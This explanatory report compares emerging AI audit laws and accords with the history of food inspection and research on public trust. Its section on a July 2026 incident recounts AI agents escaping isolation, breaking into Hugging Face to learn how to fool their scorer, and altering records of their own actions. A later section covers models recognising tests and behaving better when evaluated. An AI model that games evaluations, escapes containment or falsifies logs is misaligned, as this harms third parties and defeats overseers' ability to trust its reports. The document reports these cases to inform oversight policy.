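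Both laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the heaviest duties. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the laws' deadlines and penalties. A developer has 15 days to report a serious safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Both laws require a developer to describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors, but let it decide how much to use them.

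California came close to requiring more. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for state legislators, *SB 813* (2026), a draft of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the state's attorney general. That clause was removed before the bill became law. A similar clause was also removed from a 2025 law on companion chatbots.

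### What Illinois requires from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) kept its audit clause. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws.

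The Act uses the same two thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

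From 1 January 2028, the Act requires every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but a strict auditor can still lose next year's contract, as a strict food auditor can. The Act also sets no limit on how many years a developer may keep the same auditor.

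The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any important deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

The statute limits the audit to compliance with one section of the Act, although Latham & Watkins describe it as covering the whole Act. That section covers the framework, public reports on new models, quarterly risk summaries for the state, and the truth of the developer's statements about its risks. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would not have to check whether a developer had hidden an incident from the state.

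The main weakness is that the auditor applies the company's own standard. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to delaying any model that raises a beginner's success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 20 percentage points, and its next model raises the rate by 18. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the result honestly and followed its own rule, but cannot fail the company for setting the limit too high or for choosing a task that is a poor guide to real danger. If a later model raises the rate by 25 points, the developer may raise its limit to 30, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Similarly, DiIorio gave Jensen Farms 96 per cent because his checklist had no deduction for untreated water.

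Publication partly makes up for this. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Rival scientists and journalists could then see a limit change from 20 to 30. The public did not see the reports on PCA's peanut plant until after people had died. However, the Act also lets the developer redact the version that state officials may ask to see, so officials may learn little more than the public does.

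Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and the penalties are up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can face them for skipping the audit, making false statements or breaking its own framework. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. An unfavourable audit does not itself lead to a penalty or stop the company from releasing a model, although it could give the attorney general evidence of a breach.

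### California's verifiers and register of auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out, by January 2028, how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

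*SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) lets a verifier accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the verifier is free from the company's control, and must set up procedures for removing verifiers over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor security. Each verifier must report its methods and relevant changes in funding every year.

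A developer would need a reason to volunteer, and early versions of SB 813 offered a large one. A company with a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove. Under the enacted law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This weaker reward is probably safer, because the early drafts would have let a company choose its own certifier and use the certificate against the people its model had injured. After 1875, a British grocer who relied on a supplier's warranty could escape conviction, but the supplier could then be liable for having lied.

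The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with California's AI laws after 1 January 2029 without joining a public register. A registered auditor may not:

- audit a company in which it has a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to affect its judgment, although a reasonable fee for the audit does not count;
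- assess a system or control that it helped to design;
- assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months;
- let its staff negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. The final version dropped that ban, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company can join it once the report is finished. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules on independence instead.

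AB 1405 addresses grades that seem to cover more than they do by requiring the auditor's report to list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, along with any important gaps in the evidence. But the report goes to the company, and the bill does not require the company to publish it or send it to the state. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, but they will have trouble noticing it if they cannot read the audit.

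A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would close some of these gaps. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it for discussion in June 2026. According to the Assembly committee's description, a federal centre would license auditors and could suspend them. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year, and the auditor would judge whether the company's framework was adequate as well as whether the company followed it. The centre would receive the results and could refer a case to the attorney general.

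### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of checks. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended break-ins. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

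A board committee could be useful if it hears about problems that managers would rather ignore. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The accord mentions that future laws might adopt its measures, but until they do, a company could quietly drop the third layer without breaking any law. The FDA's 2017 advice on choosing expert panels was also voluntary, and none of the panels that researchers later examined had followed it.

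Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define independence, say who is qualified to assess, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could give specialists full access to test its models for a month, another could pay for a short review by the firm that designed its controls, and both could say they had kept the same promise. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules about who can do them. But the objection is sound, and Illinois and California both legislated on the same points.

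Latham & Watkins report that Trump signed an order in June setting up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. By August, Nolan (2026) was reporting in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials would not publish their rules for such models. The secrecy may keep dangerous details from criminals, but it prevents customers from knowing what a model had to do to pass. British ministers' assurances about beef were hard to assess for a similar reason.

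### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an accident at OpenAI gave outside investigators an unusual chance to look inside a frontier company. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, models that can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they found a way to exchange messages, got out of the test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

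OpenAI did not notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face announced the attack. Forlini (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The main activity began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff found evidence on 20 July that their own agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

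OpenAI asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned how it had compiled the data and pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

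METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had quickly worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked mainly to learn how to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

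METR charged OpenAI nothing but accepted free use of its models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates to examine, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the attack or whether its repairs would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

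METR says it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that these concerns affected its judgment when drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, although it stands by its findings. A food auditor who wants next year's contract has a similar conflict. METR charges no fee, but any company can refuse it access, which gives it a reason to be polite.

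The result was still far better than no investigation. OpenAI gave METR more access on request, and the report corrected the common belief that the agents had been trying to steal the answers. But a commenter on LessWrong's post of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted it to give outsiders the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes without needing the airline's permission. The commenter thought that if companies refuse, lawmakers should consider making such investigations compulsory after serious incidents. METR itself has called for deeper inquiries into the causes of AI misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full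 inquiry to take weeks or months.

A lawsuit could uncover evidence that METR was not allowed to examine, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. Scripps News reported that California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of deceptive safety claims. That suit might produce some of this evidence. But states usually sue only after something has gone wrong, and a company has every reason to contest each request for evidence.

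The Illinois Act might not have brought the attack to light any sooner. Nobody died, so the attack would have been reportable only if the agents had used deception to defeat OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even then, the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI announced the attack within two days of its first alert. The dangerous period was the week before the alert, when OpenAI did not know about the attack, and a reporting deadline would not have helped it find out.

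### Comparison with food inspection

Federal meat inspection differs from the new AI arrangements on almost every point that mattered in the history of food audits.

| | Meat inspection | Illinois from 2028 | California's voluntary scheme | METR's inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly taxpayers | The developer | The company, if it hires a verifier | No fee, but OpenAI supplied the computing |
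| Who picks the checker | The government | The developer | The company, from a state-approved group | OpenAI |
| Surprise | Inspectors are there every working day | Not required | Not required | None |
| Second check | Officials repeat some of the plant's readings | Not required | Not required, though the state may investigate complaints about auditors | None |
| Power to stop a sale or release | Yes | No | No | No |

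The question of who pays auditors may be harder to settle for AI than for food. Nestlé's inspectors could examine a peanut plant for $1,800, while METR used computing alone worth over 200 times as much. Few evaluators could afford that. A fund supported by all the large developers could pay instead, as a central fund paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic has proposed pooled or government funding. If someone other than the developer also assigned the auditors, a strict auditor would not have to worry about losing work.

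An auditor could make a surprise inspection of an AI developer by choosing on arrival which week of computer logs to read. PCA's staff could clean a factory the night before an audit, but a developer cannot easily tidy a year of logs if it does not know which week the auditor will choose. The auditor could also measure how long the company's alarms take to sound when a harmless agent tries to break out of the test environment. If OpenAI's auditors had done this in June, they might have discovered that nobody was likely to notice an escape for days. The Illinois Act gives auditors access to whatever is reasonably necessary, so they could probably insist on choosing the logs, but it does not require them to.

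Rechecking should be easier for AI than for food. A packing house changes between visits, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model, so a second team can repeat the first team's tests on the same model. Its answers vary somewhat between runs, but repeated runs can show by how much. States could therefore copy Gujarat's practice of repeating a fifth of the readings and catch an auditor who had invented results, though this would cost money.

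The greatest difference is the power to stop a release. A meat inspector can prevent a sale at once by withholding the mark of inspection, while the Illinois attorney general can only sue for a penalty that would be negligible for a large developer. Amodei argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Whoever made that decision would first need a test that could show a model was too dangerous to release.

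### No agreed test of a safe model

Food regulators can often state a limit as a number, such as the most melamine infant formula may contain or the temperature a hamburger must reach. They base these numbers on studies of how much poison makes an animal ill or how quickly bacteria die at a given temperature.

No comparable evidence connects a model's test score with the number of people it will harm. A catastrophe of the size the Illinois Act describes would be very rare, so there are no past cases from which to work out a safe limit. The harm would also depend on who used the model, what they already knew, and which safeguards the developer had added. A new model may appear before researchers have finished studying the last one.

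Evaluators may want to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon, whether it refuses when asked, and whether it would do something dangerous on its own initiative. Each question needs a different test, and the pass mark would have to depend on how the model is released. A model that can help but always refuses may be safe to offer as a chatbot. It would be much less safe if the developer published its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because users could then train it not to refuse.

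A good result is also less conclusive for an AI model than for food. If a competent laboratory tests a spoonful of peanut butter for salmonella and finds none, that spoonful is probably clean. But if an evaluator fails to get dangerous instructions from a model, a more skilful one may still succeed. Because every copy of a model is the same, an AI evaluator does not have to worry about untested copies, as a food inspector does about unopened cans. The evaluator does have to worry about untested questions, and there are far more of those than unopened cans.

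Industry groups see the lack of agreed standards as a reason to delay compulsory audits, but food law started without agreed standards too. British courts had to apply the early laws while experts argued over what "adulterated" meant, and American meat inspectors worked for most of a century without routinely testing for bacteria.

Many useful checks also do not require a definition of a safe model. An auditor can find out whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, whether alarms work, whether the company ran the tests it promised before a release, and who can overrule the safety staff. These questions have fairly clear answers. The failures at OpenAI in July were largely of this kind. Its isolation did not hold, and its monitoring missed an attack by hundreds of agents.

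### Models that recognise a test

Unlike food samples, some AI models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of records from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. That model now has more capable successors.

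The danger of a model recognising a test is that it may behave better during the test than afterwards. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of tasks of a certain kind. An auditor who runs 300 of these tasks has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, so a clean result would be good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. Now suppose the model recognises four tests out of five and behaves perfectly in those.

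| Tests the model recognises | Dangerous actions per 1,000 test tasks | Chance that 300 tests find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5% |
| Four in five | 2 | 55% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

If a model recognises four tests in five, the auditor would need 1,500 tests to bring the chance of missing the problem back down to 5 per cent. Extra tests are useless if the model recognises them all, and the auditor usually does not know which row applies.

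Consumer-protection regulators have also dealt with products that behaved differently under test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted to fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust while driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, and investigators could find it and prosecute people. An AI model, however, may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer intending it, so even an honest company can pass on a false result.

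In the Hugging Face attack, the agents knew that a scorer would judge them, and METR found that much of their joint effort went into deceiving it. They researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A meat plant's auditor must consider that an employee may have made up the figures in the temperature log, but an auditor of AI agents must also consider that the product itself may have falsified the records. METR had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and it described those agents as often unreliable.

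Auditors can make tests resemble ordinary work more closely, or examine a sample of what the model did in real use, much as the researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. Records of real use contain customers' private information, so the auditor would need strict rules about who could read them. Copies of the logs would be harder to falsify if they were kept on a separate system that the agents cannot reach. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has identified a situation as a test, and suppress them. When Anthropic tried this in 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that the ordinary results had been slightly too favourable. None of these methods is reliable enough yet to support a safety certificate on its own.

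### The industry's objections

Supporters of outside audits argue that a developer's own assurance tells the public little, because careless and careful companies would both say that their models were safe. The events of July suggest that a company may also not know whether its models are safe. On 15 July, OpenAI's managers could have sincerely told an official that their agents were under control. Having an outsider test the alarms can therefore help even when a company is honest.

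OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill. They may have wanted a credible mark of safety, as the big meatpackers did, or a rule that also bound their rivals. Anthropic and others asked for amendments, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, and the final version moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The companies had some influence over the law, but unlike meat inspection in 1906, the law burdens only the largest companies, not their small competitors.

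Trade associations are more critical, especially of the state of auditing. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of conduct and resources. TechNet, one of the groups, told Illinois senators that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. Senator John Curran complained that nothing in an early draft of the Illinois bill would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators then added requirements on qualifications, and LegiScan shows that Curran became one of the bill's chief co-sponsors a week later.

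The objection about standards is partly right. If auditors disagree about what counts as substantial compliance, developers can choose the most lenient, and customers will treat all their reports as equivalent. But methods may mature slowly if nobody has to use them. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to find out what works was to try a testing system. The Illinois timetable leaves 18 months for this. Auditors could also begin checking logs, alarms and record-keeping while methods for judging the models themselves are still crude, provided they state clearly in their reports what they examined.

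Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. METR's $400,000 of computing would be less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for the smallest developer that Illinois covers, and an audit ten times as expensive would still be under 1 per cent. The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious problem. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors lack knowledge of AI safety and many safety researchers have never carried out a formal audit or are not independent enough.

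Registration could make the shortage worse. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that an earlier version of California's register would cost $5–10 million a year to run. The final law lets the state recover its costs through fees. If only ten auditors registered and their fees had to cover even the lower figure, each would pay $500,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, but a small research group probably could not. The legislature could avoid the problem by paying most of the cost from taxes.

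Developers also worry that audits could leak secrets. A stolen copy of a model's weights could be worth billions of dollars, and a detailed account of its weaknesses could help criminals. These risks justify controlling what auditors take away and what the public reads, but not withholding the findings from a regulator. FDA staff routinely review confidential drug data, and a food inspector may see a secret recipe. OpenAI let METR's team read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and then agreed with the team on what to publish, so close outside scrutiny is compatible with confidentiality. Letting OpenAI decide which subjects the team could examine worked less well.

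### What ordinary deployers can still do unchecked

The framework and audit duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to companies that train frontier models. The Illinois Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, so a hospital or bank that only uses a model has no duties under the Act. The maker of a small program that ranks job applicants has none either, because training the program would take far fewer than 10²⁶ calculations.

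The type of harm matters too. Suppose a bank's scoring system wrongly refuses loans to 100 people. Nobody is killed or injured, and the loss is far below $1 billion. The Illinois auditor would have no reason to look for this fault, even if the bank had bought its system from a frontier developer. New York City's audit requirement covers only some hiring software and has the weaknesses that the State Comptroller found. The EU's duties for deployers do not apply until December 2027. Deployers can join California's voluntary scheme, but those with problems to hide are less likely to do so.

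California has considered going further. The bill AB 1018 would require developers of systems that make or assist important decisions about people to hire independent auditors and publish a summary of the results. It was still waiting for a vote in the state Senate in July 2026. Another bill, SB 503, covered both those who build and those who use biased AI in health care. An earlier version would have required the developers to submit their systems to outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement.

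A deployer may also rely too much on its supplier's audit. For example, a hospital that wants a chatbot to answer nurses' questions about doses might read that the developer has "substantially complied" with Illinois law and take this as a sign that the product is safe. But the auditor checked the developer's plans for preventing catastrophes, and nobody measured how often the chatbot gets a child's dose wrong. Desai warns that customers can mistake such limited findings for a broader endorsement. The hospital could learn more by testing the chatbot on several hundred past cases in which its pharmacists already know the correct dose, but none of these laws requires it to.

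## Whether outside checks make people trust more, and with good reason

Outside checks can raise trust, and they can help people rely on those who deserve it and avoid those who don't, but either effect can occur without the other. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot because the developer passed an audit may trust the chatbot more, even if the audit covered something else and gave the hospital no better reason to trust it.

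Onora O'Neill has long argued that more trust is the wrong aim, because trusting a crook is a mistake. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes a similar argument about AI by Busuioc and Maggetti, who want trust to match demonstrated trustworthiness.

An invented example shows how an outside check can increase trust without making it better founded. Of 100 chatbots that give advice on debt, 70 are sound and 30 are faulty. Customers are wary and cannot tell them apart, so they use only 40 per cent of each kind. An assessor then introduces a seal, and customers use 80 per cent of the chatbots that have it and 10 per cent of those that don't. A strict assessor gives the seal to 63 sound chatbots and 3 faulty ones, while a lax assessor gives it to 63 sound chatbots and 27 faulty ones.

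| Arrangement | Sound chatbots used | Faulty chatbots used | Share of use that is misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seal | 28 | 12 | 30% |
| Strict seal | 51 | 5 | 9% |
| Lax seal | 51 | 22 | 30% |

Customers use 73 chatbots under the lax seal and 56 under the strict one. A survey that measured only trust in chatbots would therefore rank the lax seal higher, even though that seal nearly doubles the use of faulty advice. Most of the evidence on trust in food and AI comes from such surveys.

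### Trust in food in six European countries

After the BSE crisis, the European Commission paid for a comparison of trust in food in Denmark, Germany, Great Britain, Italy, Norway and Portugal. *Trust in Food* (Kjærnes, Harvey and Warde, 2007) sets out the results. Interviewers completed 8,575 usable telephone interviews with people aged 18 to 80, according to a review by Ouedraogo (2012) in *La confiance dans les aliments*. They asked how safe people thought 12 foods were, and whether food had improved or got worse. The researchers also studied how each country organised its food trade and regulators.

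Norwegians were the most confident that their food was safe, followed by the British and the Danes. Germans came in between, and few Italians or Portuguese were confident. The British were the most optimistic about change, with more of them seeing improvement than decline in safety, quality, nutrition, value for money and ethics. But in every country except Norway, at least half of those interviewed had little confidence in the safety of the food they bought. *Trusting Finns*, which repeated the survey in Finland, found Finns relatively trusting too.

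In *Politicising consumer trust in food* (2006), Kjærnes and her co-authors explain trust by how shoppers, food companies and the state deal with one another. They argue that national levels of trust differ too consistently and can shift too quickly to depend mainly on how individuals judge risks. People across the six countries they studied broadly agreed about whom to trust, ranking consumer groups and other civil society organisations first, then public authorities, with companies and politicians last.

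Britain had reformed its food regulation after BSE and its shoppers were trusting, which fits the theory that checks raise trust. But Norway, which had seen the least controversy over food, was just as trusting. Salvatore and Sassatelli (2004) noted in *Trust and Food*, a paper from the same project, that countries with more serious scandals did not consistently have less trust. People also didn't trust everything that officials inspected. CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported that only one in five trusted restaurant meals or fast-food burgers, while trust in fruit and vegetables was high.

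The survey measured trust at only one time, so it cannot show whether British trust rose after the reforms. Six countries are also too few to separate the effect of food inspection from other national differences, such as those between Norway and Portugal. Trust could even lead to strong regulation, if people who already trust their government are more willing to let it set up a strong regulator. Kjærnes and colleagues conclude that Norwegians and Britons trust food in different ways. Their comparison is good evidence that institutions affect trust, but it only weakly supports crediting any particular check.

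### British trust over time

Since 2020, the Food Standards Agency has asked people who know at least a little about it whether they trust it to make sure that food is safe and accurately described. About three-quarters said yes at first. The figure dropped to 69 per cent in mid-2024 and rose to 79 per cent in mid-2025. Active distrust never exceeded 2 per cent, so people mostly moved between trusting the agency and having no strong view.

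Better inspection probably didn't cause the rise in trust. In October 2023, councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland had 9.1 per cent fewer food hygiene officers and 32.5 per cent fewer food standards officers than a decade earlier, according to Food Manufacture's *The future of food standards in the UK at risk* (2024). Food Safety News' *UK food agencies voice concerns about status of inspection activities* (2025) reported 95,000 overdue inspections, 871 of them at high-risk businesses. Councils were also testing fewer food samples than before the pandemic. The Food Standards Agency still judged that safety standards had held steady in 2024, so the public's trust was not necessarily misplaced. But few people could have known the state of the checks, so they were probably not responding to it.

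They may have been responding partly to prices. Confidence in the food supply chain was lowest in the spring and summer of 2023, just after food-price inflation in Britain had peaked at about 19 per cent. A wider European survey that year also measured more than views on safety. Food Safety News' *EU survey shows trust decline but confidence in safety* (2024) reported that only 45 per cent of people trusted food, but that measure included taste, health and sustainability, and confidence in safety remained high.

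The survey method matters even more. In the agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026), 60 to 62 per cent of an online panel said they trusted the agency in early 2026. That is at least 17 points below the figure from its main survey a few months earlier, a bigger difference than any change over time within the main survey. An older series rose from 44 to 50 per cent in three months, which *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* (Atkinson, 2010) attributes to the wording, order and response scale of the questions. The agency has changed its methods since then, so no continuous record goes back to its opening in 2000.

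In November 2017, 75 per cent of people surveyed by the Food Standards Agency said they trusted food to be accurately labelled, but only 44 per cent trusted producers and sellers to have their best interests at heart. At least 31 per cent therefore trusted the labels without trusting the motives of producers and sellers. Institutional distrust should produce this pattern if it works, but habit could also produce it.

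### What people say about AI

The largest survey of trust in AI is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Forty-six per cent were willing to trust AI systems, and 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. Only 43 per cent considered the existing rules adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, a summary of the findings. KPMG sells advice on AI controls, so it benefits if people think more controls are needed.

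Two-thirds of those surveyed already used AI regularly, so at least a fifth must have been using it without being willing to trust it. O'Neill similarly pointed out in 2002 that people who told pollsters they had lost trust still drank tap water and ate food from supermarkets. They may have trusted more than they admitted, or they may have had no practical alternative.

Willingness to trust was higher in emerging economies (57 per cent) than in advanced ones (39 per cent), although the European Union had by then passed the most extensive AI law. Strict law evidently does not guarantee public trust, but the survey could not show the effect of enforcement because most of the EU law's duties had not yet taken effect.

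*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 US survey and found that people who trusted the government were more likely to support regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. So wanting a check on companies often goes with trusting whoever would carry it out. If people distrust their government, even a well-designed inspectorate may do little to reassure them.

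### Welcoming AI because people have failed

Flanders and Nungsari used more recent data from the World Values Survey, with 40,960 respondents in 24 countries. Of those who gave an opinion, 57 per cent thought AI was good for humanity. General optimism about science and technology predicted this view better than anything else.

Flanders and Nungsari describe two ways in which trust in institutions could affect opinions of AI. People may welcome AI because they expect competent authorities to control it, or because they think the authorities are corrupt or biased and hope a machine will be fairer. Molina and Sundar (2024) found evidence for the second in the moderation of online posts, where people who distrusted other humans could be more trusting of AI. Flanders and Nungsari could not test either one because the survey did not ask whether people wanted AI to replace any particular institution.

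A citizen who has had to bribe a benefits clerk might reasonably prefer an algorithm. But the same office would choose the algorithm, supply its data and hear the appeals, and a government that cannot stop its clerks from taking bribes may not be able to audit software either. If distrust of officials commonly leads people to trust AI, that trust could be high in places where outside checks are weakest. A government would then be wrong to treat high trust as proof that its checks were working.

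### Experiments with labels

Surveys cannot easily show whether an outside check causes trust. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys and 12.4 per cent used survey experiments. Two experiments on certification labels had different results.

Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 people about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A label showing that someone had audited the system increased trust and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews, people said a label could ease their worries about privacy but did less to reassure them that the system worked well.

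*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) tested seals on more than 400 people and found that the seals generally made no difference to trust. Trust increased only among people who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. This agrees with the American survey, and with the view of Knowles and Richards that people need to see a competent authority behind the documents. A new, unknown AI auditor may therefore gain little public trust at first, however good its work.

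Experiments like these measure how people react to a label. To find out whether a label makes trust better placed, researchers would have to attach it to systems of known quality and see whether people became better at choosing the sound ones. Evidence from restaurants comes closer to such a test. Jin and Leslie found that Los Angeles restaurants' takings followed their hygiene scores only after the county introduced grade cards. In Britain, 55 per cent of people said in 2025 that they had checked a hygiene rating in the past year. Among those who had heard of the scheme, about two-thirds usually would not accept less than a 4 out of 5, up from about half in 2021–22. If they act as they say, their trust depends on what the inspector found.

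### A seal that attracted the wrong companies

In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged them for certification. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman checked certified sites against independent data on which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. He reported that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with a rival seal, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than sites without that seal.

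Dubious websites had much to gain from a seal that honest, well-known sites hardly needed. If the seal is easy to get, dubious sites will apply in greater numbers, and a shopper who looks for it will do worse than one who ignores it. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which issued such seals, had failed to carry out its promised yearly checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. California's voluntary scheme for verifying AI systems could attract the same kind of applicant if its verifiers are lenient.

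Regulators can also come to value trust for its own sake. In 2018 the Food Standards Agency said its executives had identified public trust in the agency and in food as an important indicator of success. The agency has reason to care, since people who distrust it may ignore its warnings. But an official judged by a trust score has a motive to reassure people, as British ministers did over beef. A safer measure would be how much more people trust well-run businesses than badly run ones, because reassurance alone cannot increase that difference.

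### O'Neill on accountability that damages trust

O'Neill's Reith Lectures contain the best-known argument that checking can destroy the trust it is supposed to restore. She compared such checking to pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing. She argued that governments had responded to a supposed crisis of trust with targets, performance indicators and audits. Governments tended to choose indicators because they were easy to measure, and professionals then had to work towards the indicators instead of the real purpose of their job. A school judged on exam grades, for instance, may steer pupils towards easier subjects. Teachers lose time and pride in their work, pupils get a worse education, and parents who notice have a new reason for distrust.

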